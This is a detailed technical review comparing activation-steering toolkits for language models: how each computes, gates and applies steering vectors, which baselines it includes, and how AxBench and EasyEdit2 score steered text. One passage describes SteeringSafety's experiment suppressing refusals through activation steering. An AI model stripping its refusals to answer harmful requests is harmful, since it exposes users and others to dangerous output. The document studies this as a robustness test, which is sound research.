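|---|---|---|
| Addition with a strength of −3 | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Directional ablation | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Affine ablation | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Both kinds of ablation erase the difference between the two activations, while addition preserves it. Directional ablation sets the first number to zero, which isn't neutral here because even the negative examples average 1. Affine ablation sets it to the normal value for text without the concept.

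SteeringSafety's DIM method, short for difference in means, uses that estimator to find a direction and then ablates it. It removes the direction at the input to every layer and from the outputs of attention and the MLP, so no layer can write it back into the residual stream. DIM is easy to confuse with AxBench's DiffMean, which steers by adding its vector.

Some transforms learn a change that depends on the activation. LM-Steer, which is available in both EasyEdit2 and EasySteer, multiplies the activation by a learned matrix W and adds a small part of the result:

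h' = h + εWh

Here ε has the role of the steering strength. LoReFT, another learned method in EasySteer, limits the change to a few directions, the rows of a matrix R:

h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

LoReFT resembles distributed alignment search in pyvene, except that it computes the replacement values from h itself, using a learned matrix W and a learned vector b, instead of taking them from another text. With four directions and activations of 4,096 numbers, LoReFT has 32,772 parameters to learn. Neither LM-Steer nor LoReFT fits neatly into the four parts, because training produces the estimator's output and the transform together.

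The length of the vector matters as much as the formula. In the worked example, adding the raw mean difference at a strength of 1 moves an activation by 3, while the version scaled to length 1 moves it by 1. AI Steerability 360 uses a strength of −10 in its CAA example, and SteeringSafety keeps strengths between −3 and 3. The larger strength does not by itself show that the first experiment steers harder, because SteeringSafety always scales its vectors and AI Steerability 360 makes scaling optional.

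The total steering strength also depends on how many layers are steered. Siddique and colleagues steer layers 10 to 19 of Mistral-7B at a strength of 1. Each layer adds its own vector to the residual stream, so if all ten vectors had length 1 and pointed the same way, their sum would have length 10. LAT in SteeringSafety also steers cumulatively, up to the layer its search picks, so picking a later layer means steering more layers. For example, if the range starts at layer 6 and the search picks layer 10, the code steers layers 6, 8 and 10.

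### The gate

An open gate steers every prompt, including those that have nothing to do with the goal. Conditional activation steering (CAST) adds a test. It compares the prompt's activation with a condition vector c by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

cos(h, c) = (h·c) / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

The code steers only if the cosine similarity between the activation and c exceeds a threshold. With c = (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.8, the activation (3, 1) scores 0.95 and triggers steering, while (1, 2) scores 0.45 and does not.

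The original CAST is a complete steering method with its own PCA vector. Siu and colleagues use only its gate, which they can put in front of any of their estimators and transforms. For simplicity, they take the condition vector from the candidates the estimator has already produced. They also turn off the KL filter in these experiments. Comparing gated steering with ungated steering that keeps the filter would therefore change two things at once, but they also run an ungated version without it. The documentation of IBM's *CAST* lists the method among AI Steerability 360's activation controls.

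The four-part scheme has no obvious place for token positions. A gate applied once per run cannot treat a prompt's tokens differently, because the model processes them all in the first run. SteeringSafety therefore has a separate setting for steering all tokens, only the output, or everything after the instruction. The last two options probably differ in whether they include the formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply.

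Steering only the prompt still affects the answer, because attention passes on information from the steered tokens.

### How the toolkits divide the work

EasyEdit2 computes and applies steering vectors in separate steps. Its vector generator reads the settings, iterates over the datasets and runs the chosen estimators. Users can apply the resulting vectors immediately or save them for later. The vector applier then applies one or more methods to the model, along with any steering prompts. It returns either a steered model to experiment with or files of answers for scoring. Prompting skips the generator because it needs no vector.

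Two levels of hyperparameter files control this process. A general file covers the whole experiment, from generating vectors to evaluating the answers. Each method also has its own files, usually one for computing its vector and one for applying it. These files make an experiment easier to repeat if the researcher shares both levels, because the general file alone might name CAA as the method but omit its settings.

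EasyEdit2 can also merge vectors, for example to make a model both safer and more cheerful. Linear merging takes a weighted average. TIES, a technique for combining the weights of fine-tuned models, first drops small entries and then resolves conflicts of sign. Suppose the vectors are (2, −1) and (1, 3), and TIES drops nothing. A plain average gives (1.5, 1). TIES gives (1.5, 3), because 3 is larger in magnitude than −1, so TIES leaves the −1 out of the average. DARE-TIES first deletes entries at random and enlarges the rest to compensate, so researchers need to fix the random seed to get the same vector twice.

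AI Steerability 360 wraps its controls in a steering pipeline. Calling `steer()` computes the vector and attaches the hook, and `generate()` then works as it does in Hugging Face. According to IBM's documentation, a pipeline can have only one control in each category (input, weights, activations and decoding). A user can combine CAA with a prompting method, but adding ITI as a second activation control causes an error.

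Dialz has four modules. Datasets builds or loads the contrastive pairs, and Vectors computes and applies the steering vector. Scores and Visualize take the dot product of each token's activation with the vector, without changing the activations. The user can average these values, take the highest, or use only the last token's. `SteeringModel` wraps the model and specifies the layers, `SteeringVector.train` computes the vector, and `set_control` applies it at a chosen strength.

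repeng has a similar but smaller interface. It computes a separate vector for each layer, and a wrapped model then applies the vectors. According to its package page, users can export a vector to llama.cpp, a program for running compressed models on ordinary computers, so the estimator and the transform can run in different programs. Training does not work for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, according to the same page.

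The steering-vectors library also focuses on computing and applying vectors. By default, it averages paired differences to compute a vector. It applies the vector inside a Python `with` block, which removes the hooks when the block ends. With plain PyTorch, users have to remember to remove the hooks themselves.

SteeringSafety divides a method into direction generation, selection and application, which correspond roughly to the estimator, selector and transform, with CAST as an optional gate. Its code assembles five methods from these components. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original papers and code left details open, such as where to apply LAT's vectors, and that they had to fill these in themselves. Another implementation of LAT could therefore match the original description and still steer different layers.

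### Default settings

The table compares the settings behind some of these methods. EasyEdit2 is missing because each of its methods has its own files.

| Toolkit and method | Estimator | Centring | Token read | Length of vector | Where it steers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Steerability 360, CAA | Difference in means | None | Last | Scaling to 1 is optional | One layer, set by the user |
| SteeringSafety, CAA | Difference in means | None | Last | 1 | One layer from the search, after the instruction |
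| SteeringSafety, DIM | Difference in means | None | Last | 1 | All layers, all tokens |
| SteeringSafety, ACE (affine ablation) | Difference in means | None | Last | 1 | One layer from the search, all tokens |
| SteeringSafety, PCA | PCA on all activations | Yes | Last | 1 | One layer from the search, all tokens |
| SteeringSafety, LAT | PCA on random differences | Yes | Last | 1 | Every second layer up to the selected one, all tokens |
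| Dialz | PCA on paired differences | None in the formula | Last | 1 | Layers set by the user |
| repeng, `pca_diff` | PCA on paired differences | Yes | Last | 1 | Layers set by the user |

The rows for Dialz and repeng are almost the same, but they differ on centring, which could make their vectors very different. Dialz's entry comes from the published formula. If its code passes the differences to a standard PCA routine, they will be centred anyway. Users who need the uncentred version can check the code or choose `mean_diff`, where this issue doesn't arise.

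A toolkit's written description of a method can differ from its sample code. Miehling and colleagues write that CAA adds its vector at all positions after the user's prompt, which matches SteeringSafety's version, but their sample code sets `token_scope="all"`. If this option does what its name suggests, the sample also steers the prompt, and anyone who copies it runs a different method from the one described.

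The sample uses the vector to make Llama-2-7B-chat less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with the user. In the prompt, a language researcher states a strong opinion and the model must choose (A) agree or (B) disagree. Without steering, the model picks (A), the researcher's view. With steering, it replies that it is only an AI assistant without personal opinions, and the published excerpt includes neither letter. Miehling and colleagues call this answer more balanced, though it could also be a way of avoiding the question. One example is not enough to tell whether steering the prompt contributed to this answer.

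Researchers could use SteeringSafety's modular code to test one component at a time, but even the closest pairs among its five standard methods, such as DIM and ACE, differ in two settings. DIM and CAA use the same estimator but differ in the format of the examples, the transform, and the layers and tokens they steer. A ranking of the five can therefore show which method works best on a given task, but not which component is responsible. To test the estimator alone, a researcher could keep every other setting of the PCA method and replace PCA with difference in means.

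## Which methods and baselines each toolkit includes

All five standard methods in SteeringSafety change activations, so its users can find out which works best but not whether adding a sentence to the prompt would work as well. Some other toolkits allow that comparison, although what counts as "prompting" or "fine-tuning" differs between them.

The table lists the methods included in seven toolkits. A dash means the paper or guide in the second column lists none.

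| Toolkit | Source and date | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Activation steering | SAE features | Decoding-time control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pyvene | Paper, 2024 | – | – | Interventions only; users supply the method | – | – |
| AxBench | Paper, January 2025 | One LLM-written prompt per concept | Full, LoRA, LoReFT | DiffMean, ReFT-r1 and others | Yes | – |
| Dialz | Paper, July 2025 | – | – | PCA, difference in means | – | – |
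| EasyEdit2 | User guide, March 2026 | Manual and automatic | – | CAA, LM-Steer, STA, RePS, Vector Prompt | Yes | Placeholder |
| SteeringSafety | Paper, 2026 | – | – | DIM, ACE, CAA, PCA, LAT, with CAST as an optional gate | – | – |
| EasySteer | Paper, 2026 revision | – | – | CAA, PCA, linear probe, learned vector, LM-Steer, LoReFT | Yes | – |
| AI Steerability 360 | Paper and documentation, 2026 | Few-shot examples | Wrappers for other libraries | CAA, ActAdd, ITI, CAST, PASTA | – | RAD, DeAL, SASA, Thinking Intervention |

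When its paper appeared in April 2025, EasyEdit2 included CAA, LM-Steer, SAE features and Steering Target Atoms (STA), which uses an SAE to refine a CAA vector. The toolkit's user guide, zjunlp's *An Easy-to-use Steering Framework for Editing Large Language Models*, now also lists RePS, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and Vector Prompt, which turns a prompt into a steering vector. In the paper, the developers promised decoding methods "in the future", but the guide still has only a placeholder for them.

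AxBench and EasySteer classify LoReFT differently. AxBench counts it as fine-tuning because it learns from example answers, while EasySteer counts it as steering because it changes activations without changing the weights. If LoReFT performed best in a comparison, the result would be a win for fine-tuning under AxBench's classification and a win for steering under EasySteer's.

A "yes" under SAE features applies only to models that already have a trained SAE. EasySteer gets its features from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features and their descriptions. In the EasyEdit2 experiments, Xu and colleagues mark STA as not applicable to Qwen2.5-7B, probably because they had no suitable SAE for that model.

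AI Steerability 360 is the only toolkit in the table with working decoding-time methods, which change how the model chooses its next tokens. In reward-augmented decoding (RAD), a second model scores the likely next tokens, and the decoder favours those with high scores. Decoding-time alignment (DeAL) looks further ahead, comparing possible continuations before choosing one. SASA, which IBM developed, also adjusts the choice of each token. According to IBM's *Lightweight tools for ‘steering’ LLMs down the right path*, Thinking Intervention edits the model's reasoning partway through an answer. This makes it very similar to prompting, because it changes text that the model then reads.

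Having several families of methods in one library lets researchers combine them. Miehling and colleagues combined DeAL with PASTA, which strengthens attention to chosen words, on a test of truthfulness. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the combination could give a better balance of truthful and informative answers than either method alone. They hypothesize that PASTA produces better candidate answers for DeAL to choose from.

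### Who writes the prompt

AxBench has a separate language model write a steering prompt from a description of the concept. The code puts this prompt before every test instruction for that concept. Nobody edits the prompt or compares it with alternatives.

EasyEdit2 lets researchers write a prompt manually or name a concept and have a model write the prompt automatically. The quality of an automatic prompt depends on the model that writes it. A 9-billion-parameter model writing its own prompt may write a worse one than a larger model would.

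The ready-made prompting method in AI Steerability 360 is few-shot learning, which puts examples of good answers before the question. The simplest version draws these examples at random from a pool. To make a model cheerful, an EasyEdit2 user might write "answer cheerfully", while an AI Steerability 360 user would supply a pool of cheerful replies. The few-shot score depends on the pool, the number of examples and the random draw, so a poor result would not show that a plain instruction fails.

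The choice of model also affects how prompting compares with steering. Xu and colleagues tested EasyEdit2's automatic prompts against CAA on safety and sentiment, and CAA scored higher on both tests with both models. In AxBench, prompting outperformed every steering method. One possible reason is that AxBench used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, while the EasyEdit2 tests may have used base models, which tend to continue a text instead of obeying it, so prompts have less effect on them. The EasyEdit2 paper lists its test models as Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, without the "it" or "Instruct" that marks instruction-tuned versions, although most of its demonstrations use Gemma-2-9B-it.

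CAA also had more information than the automatic prompt. It computed the sentiment vector from training data made from 2,000 labelled film-review sentences, while the prompt had only the concept. A few-shot prompt with some of the same sentences would have been a closer match.

Formatting can weaken a prompt further. The sample configuration in zjunlp's guide sets `use_chat_template` to false, which omits the special markers that separate instructions from answers in a conversation. Anyone who copies this setting for a chat model is testing prompts in a format that was rare in its training data.

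### What the fine-tuning baseline learns from

AxBench fine-tunes a separate model for each concept. Its data consist of instructions with answers, only some of which contain the concept. The fine-tuning methods use only the answers that contain it. Training raises the probability of each token in those answers, given the instruction and the tokens before it.

DiffMean uses both groups of answers but keeps only the difference between their average activations. Fine-tuning uses fewer texts and learns more from each one, including how to work the concept into a fluent reply. If fine-tuning performs better, the reason could be that changing weights is more powerful than adding a vector, or that imitating whole answers is a better way to learn. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with AxBench, helps separate these explanations. It learns a single direction from example answers, and it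 was the only steering method in AxBench that came close to prompting and fine-tuning. This suggests that some of fine-tuning's advantage comes from how it learns.

In EasySteer's experiment on made-up facts, the methods also differ in both what they learn from and how they steer. Xu and colleagues contrast truthful and false answers at the final token for CAA, PCA and the linear probe, but train LoReFT and the learned vector on question-and-answer data.

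The number of examples can also determine which method does best. According to Siu and colleagues, earlier steering papers used anywhere from 12 prompts to more than 1,000. A model fully fine-tuned on 12 examples would probably memorise them, but averaging over 12 examples can be enough to produce a usable steering vector. Comparisons with very little data are therefore likely to favour steering vectors, while fine-tuning has a better chance with thousands of examples.

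AI Steerability 360 relies on existing libraries to change weights. Joshua Berkowitz's blog lists TRL for fine-tuning, MergeKit for merging models and IBM's own aLoRA adapters. Users supply their own training data and settings, so two papers could both report a "LoRA baseline" from this toolkit and share only the formula W + BA. To make the baseline repeatable, a paper would have to give at least the training examples, the rank, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

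EasyEdit2 has no fine-tuning methods, but its guide offers a download of AxBench training data that pairs answers with and without each concept. A researcher could train a LoRA on these pairs in another library and compute EasyEdit2 vectors from the same data, though this takes more work than using a built-in baseline.

### How many attempts each method gets

AxBench tests 14 steering strengths for each concept and keeps the one that scores best on instructions it does not use for the final result. For 500 concepts, it tests 7,000 settings per steering method, while prompting uses one prompt per concept, or 500 in all.

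As a toy example, suppose a language model writes many prompts for the same concept, and their true scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Reliably picking the best of 14 prompts would raise the average score from 1.0 to about 1.17. That increase could change the order of the methods if their scores are close.

AxBench gave steering 14 attempts and prompting one, and prompting still won. A search over prompts could only have widened the gap, so the unequal budgets make the finding more convincing. The same design would be a serious problem for a paper that reported a narrow win for steering, because the extra attempts could explain the win.

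Comparing 14 steering strengths against one prompt arguably reflects how people use the two methods. A steering vector needs a search because the best strength varies between concepts and too high a strength ruins the text, while an ordinary instruction usually does something sensible on the first attempt. But if that justifies the comparison, the extra search should count against steering, and a table of final scores leaves it out.

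SteeringSafety has a similar imbalance within activation steering, since it searches several times as many settings for methods that add a vector as for those that remove a direction. AI Steerability 360 lets users choose how many settings to test and specify them as a list, a grid or a formula. Miehling and colleagues test six strengths of PASTA, from 5 to 30, and generate ten answers to each prompt to average out chance. The sweep works on any control in the toolkit, so users could also test prompting with six different numbers of few-shot examples.

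Testing the same number of settings can take longer for some methods than for others. EasyEdit2 can now use the fast vLLM engine, but zjunlp's guide lists CAA as the only method that can steer with it. Other methods, such as LM-Steer and STA, still use the slower engine. In the same amount of time, a user could test many more strengths of CAA than of LM-Steer, and might then conclude that CAA is the better method.

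### When a toolkit leaves out prompting or fine-tuning

Most of the narrower toolkits come with an argument for steering that also explains their scope. In the EasySteer paper, Xu and colleagues write that fine-tuning is expensive and can make a model forget what it knew, while prompting offers "only superficial control without behavioral guarantees". Their objection to fine-tuning is strongest for full fine-tuning, since LoRA trains far fewer parameters. The lack of guarantees is a problem for steering too, since EasySteer's happiness vector did not guarantee a suitable reply about a dead dog.

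The EasyEdit2 paper argues that steering is easier to remove, adjust and combine than fine-tuning. LoRA shares most of these advantages over full fine-tuning. Users can switch off or scale its correction BA as long as it stays separate from the original weights W. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that prompts often work well with little effort, and that increasing the strength of a steering vector does not reliably improve the result.

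Practical reasons probably matter too. As Miehling and colleagues point out, Hugging Face and others already provide good tools for fine-tuning, so the developers of a steering library have little reason to write their own. pyvene has a different purpose. Many of its users want to find where a model stores a piece of information, which prompting can't show.

These reasons explain why a toolkit has a narrow scope, but its users still need the comparison it leaves out. Suppose a company wants a chatbot to invent fewer facts. The EasySteer paper tests five steering methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and most of them make the model more accurate than it is without steering. The company could also take a minute to add "If you are not sure, say so" to the prompt. The paper doesn't report results for such an instruction, so it shows that steering can help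 but not whether it is worth setting up.

The gap also affects conclusions about side effects. SteeringSafety (Siu et al.) cites evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety and that training on human feedback can make it more sycophantic, but it measures side effects only for steering. Developers can learn from it that steering against bias can change how often a model makes things up, but can't tell whether fine-tuning for the same goal would do less damage.

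The missing baselines matter less for some of SteeringSafety's experiments. When Siu and colleagues suppress refusals, they are testing how easily someone with access to a model's activations could make it answer harmful requests. The result is informative even if a clever prompt could achieve the same. However, someone who uses a model through a company's website can write prompts but usually cannot reach its activations, so a comparison between CAA and PCA has no practical use for them.

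### Unsteered and random-vector controls

Almost every comparison includes the unsteered model, but toolkits handle it differently. SteeringSafety's measures of success and side effects both depend on the difference between the steered and unsteered scores. In AI Steerability 360, users have to add the unsteered model themselves, as a pipeline with an empty list of controls. EasySteer's web interface can show steered and unsteered answers side by side. The results tables for EasySteer and EasyEdit2 each have a row for the unsteered model.

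The unsteered model's prompt may already include instructions for the target behaviour. Miehling and colleagues test PASTA on prompts such as a request for an email of at least 500 words without commas. Their "baseline" model receives all these instructions, and PASTA only increases the model's attention to them, so the test compares PASTA with plain prompting. In EasyEdit2's sentiment test, by contrast, the unsteered model continues neutral text without an instruction to be positive.

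A random-vector control tests whether a steering vector's effect depends on its direction. Any large enough change to the activations will alter the output, so part of the effect could come from the size of the change. The researcher replaces the vector with one of the same length and a random direction, keeping the layer, strength and tokens the same. If several random vectors reduce refusals almost as much as the "refusal" vector does, that vector's direction has little to do with the result. The random vectors should go through the same search over layers and strengths, because the best of many settings may look good whatever the direction.

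None of the main results from EasyEdit2, EasySteer, SteeringSafety or AI Steerability 360 includes a random-vector control. Users can easily add one in a library that accepts any vector. In pyvene, for example, they can pass random numbers to `AdditionIntervention`.

Methods that remove a direction need a different version. If v is a random direction of length 1 and activations have d numbers, the average squared length of the part that ablation removes is

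E[(v·h)²] = ‖h‖² / d

For Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096, so removing a random direction typically takes away a component only about 1/64 as long as the activation. This will hardly change the model's behavior, so almost any meaningful direction will look impressive by comparison. A stricter control for DIM or ACE would move each activation in a random direction by the same distance the method moves it.

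## How toolkits score steered text, and what they found

In AxBench's 2025 results, prompting ranks above activation steering, but in EasyEdit2's own test it ranks below CAA. The two tests use different tasks, grading methods and rules for turning grades into a final score.

### How AxBench tests a method

AxBench covers layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, both instruction-tuned models. Each of these four sites has its own list of 500 concepts, which Wu and colleagues took from the written descriptions of SAE features. Some concepts concern ordinary text, and others concern code or mathematics.

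For each concept, a language model writes 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. Yang and colleagues reuse AxBench's templates and print them in full. For positive examples, the model is asked for an answer that relates to the concept, even if the result is not fully coherent. For negative examples, it is asked for a natural answer that never mentions the concept. If the concept is sailing and the instruction is to write a lentil soup recipe, the negative example is a plain recipe, and the positive one might tell the cook to keep a steady hand on the tiller while stirring.

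After training, the steered model answers ten instructions for each concept from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of everyday requests for testing chat models. Five of the answers are used to choose the steering strength, and the other five to compute the final score. Wu and colleagues' released code has a separate command for each step. With 500 concepts, each method's score at a site comes from 2,500 test answers.

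The judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It scores every answer 0, 1 or 2 on concept, instruction and fluency, with a different prompt for each. It gets the concept and the answer for the concept score, the instruction and the answer for the instruction score, and only the answer for fluency.

### Why AxBench uses a harmonic mean

AxBench combines the scores for concept (C), instruction (I) and fluency (F) with a harmonic mean:

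overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0. An ordinary mean is much more forgiving:

| Concept, instruction, fluency | Harmonic mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 1.33 |

The last row shows typical scores when steering has no effect and the model gives a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions sailing. An ordinary mean would give this answer two thirds of the maximum score, while the harmonic mean gives it 0. The harmonic mean also gives 0 to the opposite failure, in which the model repeats "sailing sailing sailing" and ignores the question.

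The code has to combine the scores for each answer before averaging over answers. Suppose one answer scores (2, 0, 2) and another scores (0, 2, 2). Both get 0 overall, so their average is 0. If the code first averaged each of the three scores over the answers, it would get (1, 1, 2) and an overall score of 1.2, even though neither answer was what the researcher wanted.

A drawback is that the scale is very uneven. With full marks for instruction and fluency, raising the concept score from 0 to 1 adds 1.5 to the total, but raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.5. The result therefore depends heavily on how the judge scores faint traces of a concept.

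### AxBench's results in 2025 and since

Prompting averaged 0.894 across the four sites in 2025, less than half the maximum of 2. LoReFT came next with 0.741, then LoRA with 0.615 and ReFT-r1 with 0.543. DiffMean scored 0.239 and SAE features 0.165.

Other groups have since added their own methods. The table shows some of the steering results published with Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* as of April 2026. A dash means nobody has submitted a score for that site.

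| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer | 0.917 | – | 0.742 | 1.091 | – |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| RePS | 0.720 | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE, filtered | 0.508 | – | – | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAELogits | 0.351 | – | – | – | 0.351 |
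| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

These numbers are averages of the overall score, which ranges from 0 to 2. The page labels them as a win rate against a baseline, but a win rate cannot exceed 1.

The new leader, HyperSteer, trains one network on many concepts. Given a description of a concept and the model's activations, the network produces a steering vector. HyperSteer's average score covers only two sites. Prompting averages 0.903 on the same two, so HyperSteer's lead there is about 0.014 rather than 0.023. Prompting's own scores differ by more than that between the two sites of the 2B model, with 0.698 at one and 0.731 at the other. A prompt does not act on any layer, so this difference of 0.033 must come from the two concept lists and from chance. HyperSteer and prompting were tested on the same concepts, but a lead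 of 0.014 is still weak evidence that HyperSteer is better.

The filtered SAE entry, which keeps only some of the candidate features, averages 0.508 on the two 9B sites. The original SAE method averages 0.166 on the same sites, and ReFT-r1 averages 0.516. Much of the original method's low score therefore came from the features Wu and colleagues used, an objection that later work has developed further.

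Prompting's score rises from about 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while DiffMean's stays at 0.24. A larger model is better at following instructions, such as one to mention sailing, but this doesn't help a steering vector, which doesn't rely on instructions.

Some steering methods now beat prompting on AxBench's own metric, contrary to the 2025 conclusion that prompting beats them all. HyperSteer leads prompting narrowly, RePS beats it at one site, and Yang and colleagues report that A-PSR, a 2026 method, gets a higher overall score. All three methods learn their interventions by training. No method that simply computes a direction from activations comes close to prompting.

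### Recognising a concept is a different skill

AxBench also tests whether a method can detect a concept in existing text. The method scores each text, and AxBench reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Stanford NLP reports that DiffMean scores highest at detection, with 0.942, just ahead of a linear probe (0.940), ReFT-r1 (0.938) and prompting (0.929). SAE features reach 0.695. Although the probe is nearly the best at detection, it is the worst steering method, scoring 0.098. This agrees with the pyvene experiment on gendered names, in which probes could detect gender in many places where changing it had no effect.

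A direction gives each token a score, so the code has to pool these into one score for the text. The AxBench preprint describes both max pooling, which takes the highest token score, and mean pooling, which takes the average. The two methods can rank the same texts differently. If one text has the token scores 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 and another has 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, max pooling ranks the first text higher (8 against 2), while mean pooling ranks the second higher (2 against 1.6).

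The README by Wu and colleagues gives the commands for the detection test but does not specify the pooling, so anyone comparing a new detector with the leaderboard has to look it up in the scoring code. The pooling does not affect the steering scores, because the judge scores the text, not the activations.

### EasyEdit2's own test

EasyEdit2 can score text with fixed rules, classifiers or LLM judges. For the LLM judge, the user names a concept, and a model such as GPT-4 scores how well the text expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is, as in AxBench. Xu and colleagues, however, used classifiers in their published comparison.

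The safety training data came from 2,000 online comments in a dataset labelled for toxicity. The test used 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for a model to continue. Google's Perspective API rated the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1, and the safety score is the percentage rated below 0.5. For sentiment, the models continued neutral text, and the score is the percentage of continuations that a classifier labelled positive.

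| Method | Gemma-2-9B, safety | Gemma-2-9B, sentiment | Qwen2.5-7B, safety | Qwen2.5-7B, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.29 | 59.38 | 58.38 | 55.54 |
| Automatic prompt | 58.96 | 66.96 | 60.13 | 62.16 |
| CAA | 64.72 | 72.76 | 66.88 | 66.32 |
| STA | 63.55 | 72.78 | – | – |
| LM-Steer | 63.80 | 60.38 | 73.47 | 59.38 |

On Gemma, the automatic prompt raised safety by 0.67 points, or about eight continuations in 1,200. In a sample of that size, a percentage near 60 has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the prompt may have had no effect. CAA's gain of 6.43 points, or about 77 continuations, is too large to attribute to sampling error. CAA and STA are effectively tied on sentiment, with scores 0.02 points apart.

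LM-Steer did best on safety with Qwen but hardly changed sentiment with Gemma. No method in this comparison was best for every task and model, even though the same researchers tested them all with the same toolkit and the same models.

With the cut-off at 0.5, a continuation whose toxicity falls from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a success, but a much larger fall, from 0.95 to 0.55, does not.

Xu and colleagues measured fluency with n-grams, short sequences of neighbouring words. Metrics of this kind usually compute the entropy of the sequences:

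H = −Σ f log₂ f

Here f is each distinct sequence's share of all sequences. If a text is one letter repeated, like the string of o's that ended the television pitch, every pair is the same and H is 0. If four different pairs occur equally often, H is 2. The metric catches repetition well, but it would give a high score to words in random order.

On Qwen's sentiment test, LM-Steer lowered fluency from 5.03 to 3.32 and the automatic prompt lowered it to 4.14, while CAA barely changed it (5.05). On Qwen's safety test, by contrast, CAA lowered fluency from 4.71 to 4.37 and the prompt left it almost unchanged. EasyEdit2's results table lists fluency in its own column, so a method can rank first for safety or sentiment even if its output reads badly. In AxBench, poor fluency would lower the overall score.

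### Why prompting wins one test and loses the other

| | AxBench | EasyEdit2's test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Instruction-tuned Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, possibly base models |
| Goal | Mention a given concept | Avoid toxicity, or sound positive |
| Test texts | Requests | Text to continue |
| Scorer | GPT-4o-mini | Toxicity and sentiment classifiers |
| Relevance to the request | Part of the score | Not measured |
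| Layers steered in Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 24 |

The kind of model is probably the most important difference. If Xu and colleagues used base models, their automatic prompt was at a serious disadvantage, because base models tend to continue a prompt rather than follow its instructions.

The goals also differ. AxBench's template for writing steering prompts includes an instruction to mention the concept even when it seems out of context. The concept judge rewards almost exactly this, and a model can do it in a single sentence. Toxicity is harder to avoid by instruction because the model has to avoid it in every sentence while continuing an opening that may already be leading toward toxic text.

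The scorers could also favour different methods. CAA's safety vectors were trained on comments labelled by Jigsaw, the Google unit that also makes Perspective. Perspective was built on similar judgements about toxicity, which gave CAA an advantage the automatic prompt did not have.

The choice of layer affects steering but not prompting. In AxBench, DiffMean on Gemma-2-9B scores 0.322 at layer 20 and half that at layer 31. Even the higher score is less than a third of prompting's, so the layer alone is unlikely to explain the reversal.

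A researcher can't learn much from EasyEdit2's table about getting a chat model to mention a product, or from AxBench about getting a base model to write less toxic text. Running EasyEdit2's safety test on Gemma-2-9B-it, with a proper chat format, would show how much of the disagreement between their results comes from instruction tuning.

### Tasks and repeated trials in AI Steerability 360

AI Steerability 360 lets researchers define their own tests. A `UseCase` class describes the task and holds the evaluation data and metrics. Its two main functions are `generate()`, which produces model answers from the data, and `evaluate()`, which scores them. A metric can be an ordinary calculation or an LLM judge, and it can apply to any task or only to one.

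The worked example by Miehling and colleagues uses IFEval, a set of requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. `StrictInstruction` measures whether the answer meets the constraints, which is the goal of the steering. `RewardScore` measures the quality of the answer using a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. With both metrics, users can detect when a method meets the constraints but produces bad writing.

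A `Benchmark` class then runs several steering pipelines on the same use case. For methods with adjustable settings, a `ControlSpec` object specifies which values to try.

Miehling and colleagues varied the strength of PASTA, the method that increases attention to chosen words, on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They found the best compromise between answer quality and instruction following at a strength of about 10 to 15. Above this range, answers got worse and the model followed fewer of the instructions that PASTA was meant to emphasise. A comparison that tested PASTA only at a strength of 30 could have made the method look bad because of a poorly chosen setting.

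The `num_trials` setting controls how many answers the benchmark generates for each prompt. If a model follows a particular request 60% of the time, a single answer can still only score 0 or 1. The average of ten answers estimates the 60% rate with a standard error of about 0.15, and averaging over many prompts reduces the error further.

Repeated trials average out only the randomness in how the model generates its answers. All ten answers come from the same steering vector, so if the training examples happened to produce a poor vector, ten trials only give a more precise estimate of how that vector performs. To see how much the examples matter, the researcher has to recompute the vector from different examples.

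### How far to trust an LLM judge

Wu and colleagues checked AxBench's judge against five people, who each rated 30 steered answers from six methods. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.58 between the judge and the people, and 0.57 among the people. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no agreement.

The judge therefore agreed with a person about as well as another person did. That is reassuring about the judge, but a correlation of 0.57 also means that people often disagreed about the same answer. Averaging over 2,500 answers removes most of the random disagreement but not a consistent bias. If the judge scores prompted answers slightly higher for their tidy style, prompting gains on every concept, and a larger test would repeat the error. Five people rating 30 answers each provide 150 ratings, or about 25 per method if they were spread evenly, which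 is too few to detect a small bias towards one method.

The judge's instructions also don't include checking whether the answer is true. The concept judge ignores grammar and coherence, the instruction judge considers only whether the topic matches, and the fluency judge sees the answer without the question. If the concept is Italian food and the question is about the capital of Spain, the answer "The capital of Spain is Lisbon, where many restaurants serve carbonara" could get full marks from all three.

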